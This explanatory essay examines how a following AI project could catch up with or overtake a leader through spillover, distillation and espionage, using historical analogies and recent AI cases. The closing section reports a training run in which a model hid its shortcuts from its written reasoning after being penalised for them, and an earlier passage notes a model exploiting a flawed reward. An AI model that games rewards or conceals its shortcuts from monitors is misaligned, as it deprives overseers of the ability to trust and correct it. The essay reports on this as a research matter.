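# How a later AI project could overtake the leader through technological spillover and espionage

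## What would it mean for a later AI project to overtake the leader?

A small number of organisations build the most capable AI systems. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; in China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z AI and Alibaba. The project with the most capable systems at a given time is the leader, and those behind it are followers. Followers learn from the leader by reading what it publishes, using its products and hiring its former staff, and some also steal from it. It is hard to settle whether this can take a follower past the leader or only level with it, partly because people mean several different things when they call a project "behind".

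### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Suppose a single score could sum up what an AI system can do. The leader's best system scores 100, and the leader has been gaining 10 points a month. The follower's best system scores 70, and the follower gains 5 points a month. The capability gap is 30 points. The lag is three months, because the leader was at 70 three months ago. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach 100 if the leader stopped today, which is six months. If both continue at their current rates, the follower never catches up, because the gap grows by 5 points a month.

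The gap and the lag can also change independently. If both projects sped up to 20 points a month, the gap would stay at 30 points, but the lag would soon fall to a month and a half. Anyone who tracked only the lag would think the follower was closing the gap.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, draws the same distinctions in a model of two national AI programmes. In the paper's illustrative case, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted, because much of the follower's speed came from the leader's discoveries.

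Real measurements are messier. In July 2026 Moonshot released a large model, Kimi-K3, and the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated how far it trailed the best American systems. On the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The blogger then extrapolated the progress of the two fastest Chinese labs and estimated that they would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April, in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after that release. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from the choice of starting date, as late December is a little over five months after Kimi-K3's release. The extrapolation is also not quite a catch-up time, because the Chinese labs built up that trend while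 the leader was still advancing and its knowledge was still leaking to them.

Overtaking means moving ahead of the leader, and whether a project has done so can depend on the measure used. The blogger scaling01 found that the Chinese trend line crosses the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's index, another composite score. The blogger distrusts the first result because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of that index, and a lab can train towards well-known tests of these kinds. On the Arena score, American and Chinese models have swapped the top place several times since early 2025, and the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index report, as quoted by Futurism. A few weeks at the top of a public ranking are weak evidence of overtaking, though, because the leader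 may have a stronger model that it has not released.

### Spillover, espionage and the case in between

Knowledge can reach a follower through spillover or espionage. Spillover is knowledge that arrives without theft, through publications, products, hiring or observation. Espionage means obtaining an organisation's secrets covertly, through insiders or break-ins. For example, a follower could learn the same training method from a published paper, which is spillover, or from an internal document that an employee secretly copied for it, which is espionage.

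Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, falls somewhere between spillover and espionage. The follower sends the leader's product a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This looks like spillover, because the follower never enters the leader's computers and the product is meant to answer questions. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it through thousands of fraudulent accounts, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. That looks much more like espionage. Anthropic also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", because developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to whose model the labs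 used and how they got access to it. Fortune (2026) treated the case as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and there is no generally accepted answer.

### What a leading project has

How much spillover or espionage could help a follower depends on which of the leader's assets it can obtain. A leading project has roughly six kinds of asset, and some are much easier to transfer than others.

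- Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, cannot be copied, so a follower has to buy, rent or build its own.
- Model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are a computer file, and whoever copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware.
- Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that give a more capable model for the same compute, can be copied, and some are short enough to explain in a conversation.
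- Training data can be copied too, although a project with many users keeps generating new data that a one-time thief will not have.
- Infrastructure software, the code that keeps thousands of chips working together, can be copied as text, but it may need substantial rewriting before it runs well on a different set of machines.
- Skilled staff cannot be copied, only hired, and they bring tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people have but cannot easily write down.

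The assets that are easy to copy mostly determine where a project stands when it copies them, while compute and staff have more to do with how fast it moves afterwards. Chinese executives seem to see their own position this way. The Decoder reported that at a summit in Beijing they described American computing infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger than China's. Justin Lin, who headed Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent.

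### Bostrom's frontrunner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the order in which AI projects arrive could matter more than it does in most industries, where it mainly affects profits. Chapter 5 asks whether one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If that can happen, a follower that overtakes the leader shortly before that point would gain the advantage instead, but one that is slightly later may no longer be able to compete.

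Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, the transition from AI that roughly matches a human to AI that far exceeds one. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

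An example in the chapter shows why a short head start may still be enough. The takeoff takes a year, and the leader enters it six months before its nearest rival. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the leader reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the AI's improvement comes mostly from the AI itself. The system then reaches strong superintelligence in the last three months. The leader finishes at month twelve, while the follower does not reach the crossover until month fifteen. The lag is six months throughout, but the capability gap becomes enormous.

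Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leader and helps those behind, but he doubts that the help keeps growing as a follower drops back. Just as a cyclist who falls too far behind the pack loses its shelter, a distant follower may no longer understand what the leader is doing, or may lack the technical base that the leader's newer methods depend on. A leader far enough ahead might also sabotage its rivals or stop its information from leaking.

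To judge how long head starts usually are, Bostrom lists six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
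| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Deployed intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The dates depend on definitions. For example, the figure of 36 months runs to the Soviet test of 1955, in which fusion supplied most of the power, but the Soviet Union had already tested a device with some fusion reactions in 1953. Bostrom notes that espionage and open sources often helped the second project, most famously with the Soviet fission bomb, and that seeing a rival succeed can encourage others to try. He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

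Six cases is a small sample, and all of them needed heavy engineering. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI and gives one example: British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics found and published them. So a secret lead of several years is possible, at least when few people know there is anything to look for. The table also stops at the second country's arrival, so it cannot show whether that country then went ahead. The wider version in the book, which covers ten countries, does contain some reversals. For example, France tested a fission bomb four years before China, but China tested a fusion bomb a year before France.

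### The case against a runaway leader

The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book when it came out. For this chapter, her *Superintelligence 7* (2014) included a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size. It also usually earns more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. Larger groups therefore overtake smaller ones. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

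One participant replied that this set the bar too high, because a project could dominate without producing half the world's output, for instance by stealing. Christiano answered that a rich project was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with taking other people's. The size of the jump also depends on the project's budget, and budgets have grown. Futurism reports that private American investment in AI was $258.9 billion in one recent year. A project with a tenth of that would need roughly a 400-fold jump to reach the same ten trillion dollars of output. That is still a large jump, but the argument from small size is now much weaker.

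The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed a different step in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He pointed out that a leader need not innovate faster than the whole world, because it can use everything the world publishes and keep its own discoveries secret. Public discoveries then help every project equally, so only secret ones give a project an advantage. Kokotajlo listed leaks, spies and sales as the ways these secrets reach other projects, and guessed that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as AI research. He later became somewhat less confident, and the original argument "made a big mistake", according to a note on the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the essay. The point about secrecy does not depend on the rest of the essay, and it implies that the rate of leakage is one of the main factors in whether a lead grows.

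*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, has since modeled this disagreement by simulating a leading and a following economy under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The simulations produced two broad outcomes. In one, the early lead erodes because technology spreads and investment is slow. In the other, the leader extends its lead by using data from wider use and spending its profits on more hardware, which can happen without any AI improving itself.

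Domination may also be unrealistic. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite far greater power. Rivals may still act on the prospect of domination. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that states which expect the first superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would have good reason to spy on whoever is building it, or even to attack. If they are right, a leader that looks close to winning should expect more attempts to steal its secrets.

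The reading group also discussed how much a successful theft would help a rival. Bostrom wrote that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it was watching the leader closely. A participant with the username Larks asked why, since anyone who had the leader's code could run it. Another participant replied that the code might be specific to the leader's computing resources, and that the rival might be slow to accept that the leader's approach was better.

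A later project must meet two conditions to overtake the leader. First, it must get knowledge from the leader that it can use with the machines and people it has. Second, it must then advance faster than the leader, largely through its own research, because a follower that has caught up has little left to copy. In Gan's model, if the leader keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the follower never passes it, however much knowledge leaks.

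## What can a follower learn from the leader without stealing anything?

A follower can lawfully learn a good deal by seeing that something is possible, reading what the leader publishes, studying its products, downloading public model weights, and hiring people who worked on the technology. These channels differ a lot in speed and in whether they provide a hint, a method or a finished model.

### Knowing that it can be done

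The news that a goal is achievable spreads fastest. It doesn't reveal the method, but it assures a follower's managers and funders that money spent on the problem will not be wasted. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, started without that assurance. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) reprinted a passage in which the physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote the project's official history, recalled that the scientists thought they needed a working chain reaction to convince the army and sceptical colleagues that the idea was not a "pipe dream". After Hiroshima, scientists in other countries no longer had to convince anyone that an atomic bomb was possible.

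The Federation of American Scientists has argued that American scientists knew the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb once its existence became known, with or without espionage. The federation was defending scientists accused of passing secrets, so it had a motive to play down what spies contributed. The Soviet Union also had spies inside the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima, which makes it very hard to tell how much simply knowing that the bomb existed helped.

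AI companies give this kind of news away all the time, because they announce results to win customers and investors.

### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States government released Smyth's history, the Smyth Report. The army printed about 1,000 copies, and Princeton University Press published a tidier edition in September. The government also sold copies to the public, and one buyer paid thirty-five cents.

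Smyth described the physics and the scale of the effort. He also explained which methods of producing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium had worked, and roughly how. He left out most of the engineering detail and implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb, which squeezes plutonium with conventional explosives.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on the historians Michael Gordin and Alex Wellerstein, explains why General Leslie Groves, the project's security-minded director, allowed this. Some officials believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and many expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents easily anyway. Groves also worried about journalists and the project's tens of thousands of former employees, who were likely to start talking. A single official account would show them what they could and could not discuss.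 He feared that without one, leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

Soviet translators soon produced a careful Russian version of the Smyth Report, which circulated widely. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled reading a copy in a labour camp and later lecturing on it to his cellmates. According to Gordin, Soviet engineers used the report as a guide to separating the explosive form of uranium from the common one, and as "a checklist of problems that needed to be solved". It was also a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the state drafted into the project. The report's omissions were useful too, because a method that Smyth did not mention had probably failed.

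One deletion backfired. The army's edition included a sentence about an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which by-products of the chain reaction nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. The Princeton edition dropped the sentence, but the Russian translation, made mainly from that edition, contains it word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail. The British edition had kept the sentence in any case.

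Groves guarded the technical details and thought the general outline fairly harmless. His critics thought the outline would save a rival the most time, and Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong". A project that knows which problems it will meet can assign people to them early, and many of the details then emerge as they work. But neither Groves nor his critics knew that Soviet spies were supplying many of the omitted details at the same time, which made the report more useful than it would have been on its own.

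### How fast companies copy each other's products

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study of the cost and time needed to copy a new product legally. According to Mansfield's later account in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers used the innovating firm's estimates.

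The study counted every cost from the first applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing, including the cost of inventing around any patent. On average, an imitator spent about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 per cent of the time. The results varied widely, and for about half the products the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator.

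For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In many of these cases the innovator had better know-how, built up through long experience with related products, that nobody could get from a patent or the product itself. Patents did little to stop copying. Rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish information it was keeping secret.

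The imitator's total delay also depends on when it starts. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and learned the details of a new product or process within about a year.

Suppose a product takes three years to develop and a rival needs 70 per cent of that time, or about 25 months. If the rival hears of the project in month 15 and starts at once, it finishes in month 40, only four months after the innovator. If it waits until the details leak a year after launch, it finishes in month 73, about three years behind. The first case is optimistic, since a rival that knows only of the decision to develop the product has much less to copy. Still, an early rumour may help a rival more than a complete description that arrives late.

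Published science also spreads more quickly than technology. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to track ideas through the American economy, and estimated the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears some time after someone has read and used the work, so these figures probably overstate how long the ideas took to arrive.

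Some followers benefit more than others. Mansfield also found that firms and countries with large research budgets were quicker to adopt what others had invented, partly because their own researchers could judge and adapt it. But being good at using others' inventions does not make a firm good at leading. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm. They had no such advantage when they built on their own technology, which a follower needs to do to overtake the leader.

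### From o1 to R1 in four months

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers). OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 per cent.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's gain to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with the compute used for this training and with the compute used to think about each problem. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards, the training data or the size of the model. It also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead, citing "competitive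 advantage" as one of its reasons.

A follower therefore knew which general approach worked, that more compute would make it work better, and roughly how large the gain could be. It still had to work out what to reward and how to run the training.

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It already had two of the main ingredients: V3, a large general model it had released in December 2024, and group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm its researchers had published earlier that year.

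*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the training worked. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. A program checks each one, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against test cases, and gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

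If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. The older standard method usually needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an answer should do. Comparing answers within the group removes that need.

DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any examples of human reasoning. It rewarded only correct answers and a required layout. Over 10,400 training steps, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME and increasingly checked and revised its own work. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. DeepSeek estimated that training both models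 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the much larger cost of training V3.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1, December 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

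R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It remained far behind on factual recall, which probably depends more on the underlying model than on training with checkable answers. DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's own reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China. On the 2025 AIME, which neither company could have trained on, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent.

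It is unclear how much of this DeepSeek owed to OpenAI's announcement. The blog post *DeepSeek* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found large gains from this kind of training, so DeepSeek may have been working on it before September. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had also trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The true lag was longer than the four months between the two announcements, because OpenAI had a working o1 for some time before it told anyone.

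Even so, four months is very short by Mansfield's standards. An AI developer does not have to build a new factory for each product, and DeepSeek already had the chips, the base model and the staff. A project without them could have read the same announcement and made little use of it.

DeepSeek then published far more than OpenAI had. Its paper gave the reward rules, the training settings and the results at each stage, and described cases where the model learned to exploit a flawed reward. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), AI researcher Huan Sun said that almost all the work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could read the paper too, and had more compute to apply whatever was new in it. DeepSeek had come close to the leader on several tests, but by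 publishing its method it gave up most of the advantage its improvements might have brought.

### Published weights

DeepSeek also published R1's weights. Publishing weights transfers capability itself, almost immediately. A developer who downloads them can build on the model, but does not get the training data or the experience of having trained it. DeepSeek built on other companies' weights in this way, taking four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models and training them further on about 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The six models became much better at reasoning without going through reinforcement learning themselves.

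A follower that downloads weights only reaches the level of whoever published them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so published weights mostly help distant followers catch up with nearer ones. They cannot take anyone past the leader without substantial further work.

### People who change employer

Hiring is the main lawful way to get the tacit knowledge that Mansfield's imitators lacked. An experienced researcher knows, for example, which approaches looked promising but failed, and has a sense of what to try next. Employees may take their general skills to a new employer, but not confidential files.

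Knowledge gained through hiring takes time to become useful. *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff* (Lee and Allen, 1981) described hiring as an important way for a firm to acquire new technology, but found that new research staff take considerable time to settle in. Employers can also limit this transfer. A study by Rajshree Agarwal, Martin Ganco and Rosemarie Ziedonis, as described by the research organisation SSTI, found that semiconductor firms with a reputation for suing over patents lost less knowledge when their inventors left.

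People also share know-how without changing jobs. Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven American steel firms for *Cooperation Between Rivals* and found that engineers informally traded production know-how with engineers at competing firms. Engineers generally do this because they expect something useful in return, so a project that is far behind and has little to offer will probably learn less.

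AI companies compete intensely for researchers. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, the hosts referred to "constant recruiting raids". Leading companies can benefit from this competition as well as followers. In 2026 John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on Google DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Anthropic was already one of the leading companies. If the best researchers prefer to work where the best models and the most compute are, hiring may widen a lead as often as it narrows one.

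### Leading companies publish less

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and after ChatGPT's release investors worried that Google had lost its early lead. This may be the clearest case in AI of a leader's own paper helping a follower to pass it, although OpenAI also had to decide to build much larger models and turn them into a product.

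In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers "for general use now" (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Former staff also said that the company had held back results that made its own models look weak and work that exposed flaws in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

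According to the blog post *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because a company can publish that many and still withhold the few that would help a competitor most.

Documentation of new models has also become thinner. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google took three weeks to add a six-page description of Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing a preview of the model in 2025, and that British lawmakers complained the description lacked any substantive detail on outside testing. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that by July 2026 Google had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work within a year, as part of what the Financial Times described as an overhaul of DeepMind's research strategy. The AlphaFold papers were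 among the company's best-known open research. The move fits with a shift from open science towards products, though it does not prove that DeepMind publishes less.

A six-month embargo on papers matters most for close followers such as Moonshot, which scaling01 put less than six months behind the American frontier in July 2026. By the time a paper appears, such a follower will often have worked out or replaced what it describes, while a project two years behind loses little by waiting.

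The other channels are harder to close. A company that sells its best model cannot hide what the model can do, so followers learn what is possible. They can also study the model's answers, even if the company hides the reasoning behind them. Secrecy also makes staff more valuable to rivals, because they know things that are unpublished. It may encourage them to leave too, since researchers build their careers on published work.

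Leaders that keep their own methods private can still read what followers publish. As long as DeepSeek and others release detailed papers and weights, published research may help the leaders more than it helps the followers. A follower that hoped to overtake the leader would then have good reason to stop publishing too.

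## How can a leader's failures speed up the project behind it?

When a leader fails, a follower may learn which approaches to avoid, and it may also gain time to catch up while the leader slows down or stops to deal with the consequences. A failure doesn't always bring both benefits. A leader that drops a method after a failed experiment barely slows down, but a follower that hears about the failure can skip the method. If a fire destroys the leader's data centre, the leader loses months, but its rivals learn very little.

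### What a dead end is worth

Suppose a problem has ten possible solutions. Each costs $1 million to try, and exactly one works. The leader has no idea which, so it tries them in random order until it succeeds. The right one is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so the leader spends $5.5 million on average.

A follower that knows $k$ of the dead ends has only $10-k$ approaches left, and its average cost in millions of dollars is

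$$\frac{(10-k)+1}{2} = \frac{11-k}{2}$$

On average, the follower spends $4 million to find the right approach if it knows three dead ends, $3 million if it knows five and $1 million if it knows all nine. Each known dead end saves the follower $500,000, although the leader spent $1 million discovering it. The saving is smaller than the leader's cost because a follower searching at random would have found the right approach before trying that dead end half the time.

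Now suppose the leader succeeds and hides which approach worked, its most valuable secret, but all its failures leak. It will have failed 4.5 times on average, so the follower's search will cost an average of $3.25 million, about 40 per cent less than if nothing had leaked.

Learning which approaches failed can let the follower catch up with the leader, but it does not put the follower ahead. Suppose the leader has tried five approaches without success, and the follower learns all five results without repeating the work. Both now have the same five approaches left, one of which works. If they work at the same speed and choose independently, each has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a tie. If the leader also has to pause for the time it takes to try one approach, the follower's chance of finishing first rises to 60 per cent and the leader's falls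 to 24 per cent.

All this assumes that the five approaches the leader reported as failures really don't work. If one of them does work and the leader botched it, a follower that trusts the reports will try the other five without success and then have to go back to the leader's five. It will spend $8 million on average, more than if it had known nothing about the leader's failures.

### The Comet

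The de Havilland Comet, built in Britain, was the first jet airliner. The state airline BOAC began carrying passengers on it in May 1952. According to *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, the Comet was five years ahead of its competition.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying the aircraft while de Havilland modified every part it thought might have been responsible. But *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an accident history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that nobody suspected metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The Comet did not carry airline passengers again for four years.

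Government engineers put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after about 3,060 flights, real and simulated, whereas De Havilland's own test section had survived 16,000. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955) gave at least part of the reason. De Havilland had earlier pressurised that section to twice the working pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the most stressed points and relieved the stress there. The Comets that carried passengers had not been treated this way, so De Havilland's test made them look much safer than they were.

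Anyone could buy the report for eight shillings. It estimated that the stress near the window corners was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch, far higher than de Havilland had suspected. It advised manufacturers to measure stress throughout the structure and said they would probably need to test two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. It also reprinted de Havilland's plan to use thicker metal and redesign the windows and other openings. The report therefore gave competitors the diagnosis, a better test and an outline of the repair.

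Boeing's 707 and Douglas's DC-8 later won most of the sales. *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* says both companies learned from the Comet and adopted "fail-safe" features, which let other parts of the structure carry the load if one part cracks. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, later recalled that American manufacturers had told him privately that they would have run into the problem if de Havilland hadn't done so first. The lesson was also cheaper for the American companies to apply, because they could change a design on paper while de Havilland had to rebuild or scrap finished aircraft.

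But the delay and the newer designs probably explain more of their success than the lesson does. Boeing flew the 707 prototype in July 1954, before the inquiry had reported. The plane already had more sharply swept wings than the Comet, with engines hung beneath them instead of buried inside.

Without the delay, de Havilland might have been the only Western company with a jet airliner in service for more than four years. Several American airlines, including Pan Am, had ordered a larger Comet that never went into production. The redesigned Comet 4 was still the first jet in transatlantic passenger service. BOAC began flying it between London and New York on 4 October 1958, and Pan Am followed with the 707 later that month. But the Comet lost the market because the American jets were larger, faster and cheaper to run. BOAC had agreed in 1956 to buy 707s, and de Havilland delivered only 76 Comet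 4s.

The crashes used up de Havilland's head start, but Boeing and Douglas overtook it by building better aircraft. Without the crashes, de Havilland would have had more time and money to build a competitive successor, though it might still have failed.

### Do companies act on their rivals' failures?

The drug industry is useful for studying how companies respond to a rival's failure, because they have to register their trials and usually announce when they abandon a drug. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) examined projects that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is normally the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared how often companies dropped their own projects with and without news of a rival's failure, adjusting for projects being more likely to end at some stages than at others. He also sorted the failures by whether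 the rival's drug was for the same disease and whether it worked in the same way.

| The rival's failed drug | Effect on the rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Rose by 18 per cent |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No change on average |

When a rival's drug for the same disease fails, the remaining companies can expect a larger share of the market, which is a reason to carry on. Companies with similar drugs were nonetheless much more likely to stop, so the evidence against the technology must have outweighed the prospect of a larger market share.

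Two drugs with the same flaw may fail around the same time, which would look as if one company had learned from the other. Krieger ran several checks and concluded that this did not explain the results. Some companies also said they stopped trials because a rival's drug had failed. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own similar drug, citing the competitor's failure, and Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another such drug.

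The total effect was modest. Krieger roughly estimates that if companies could not have learned from each other's failures, they would have spent 3.7 per cent more total time running phase II trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Most failures are not close enough to a rival's project to change its plans.

The effect also depends on how far along a project is. In Krieger's model, a company's confidence in its drug is a weighted average of public evidence and its own results, and its own results count for more as they accumulate. The data fit the model, since projects in the final stage of trials reacted less to every kind of news. A follower with few results of its own should therefore gain more from the leader's failure than the leader would gain from the follower's failure.

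*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* summarises the result: the chance of a successful launch rose as failed launches accumulated. It adds that studies of historical records mostly find such learning, whereas researchers who interview managers tend to be surprised that organisations learn from failure at all.

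If organisations learn this much from their own failures, a failure can also help the leader. The leader has the measurements, the wreckage and the engineers who built the rocket, while a rival may know little more than that it exploded. A leader that can recover might extend its lead in knowledge, even though it has lost time.

### Failures that rivals never see, or misread

University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes the rocket launch industry as one where failures are "high profile and hard to conceal". Most research failures happen in private, and a company has little reason to publish a dead end if its rivals might waste money on the same one.

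Even drug companies, which have legal duties to report, are slower to disclose failures than successes. Before the United States tightened its reporting rules in 2017, companies disclosed the results of about 85 per cent of successful phase II trials within two years, but 60 per cent of unsuccessful ones. Afterwards the figures were 92 and 75 per cent. Krieger adds that a company may announce a failure long before it publishes any detailed results, if it publishes them at all.

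A rival that knows only that a drug was unsafe cannot tell whether to abandon its own similar drug. In a review of 142 AstraZeneca projects that Krieger cites, about half the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's effect on its intended target in the body. Any drug with the same target would probably have the same problem. The other half came from unintended effects elsewhere, which a different molecule might avoid.

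The people closest to a failure can misread it too. After the Elba crash, the investigating committee thought fire was the most likely cause. A competitor that copied de Havilland's changes in March 1954 would have protected its engines but left the cabin unchanged.

AI training failures are easier to hide than crashes or drug trials. A failed run happens on a company's own computers, and outsiders may never learn of it. The public record therefore consists mostly of failures that a company chose to describe or could not keep quiet.

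### Two AI failures of 2026

In October 2026, Google chose to describe a training failure in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant to apply only to the model's behaviour, but it was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought it had gone much better than it had.

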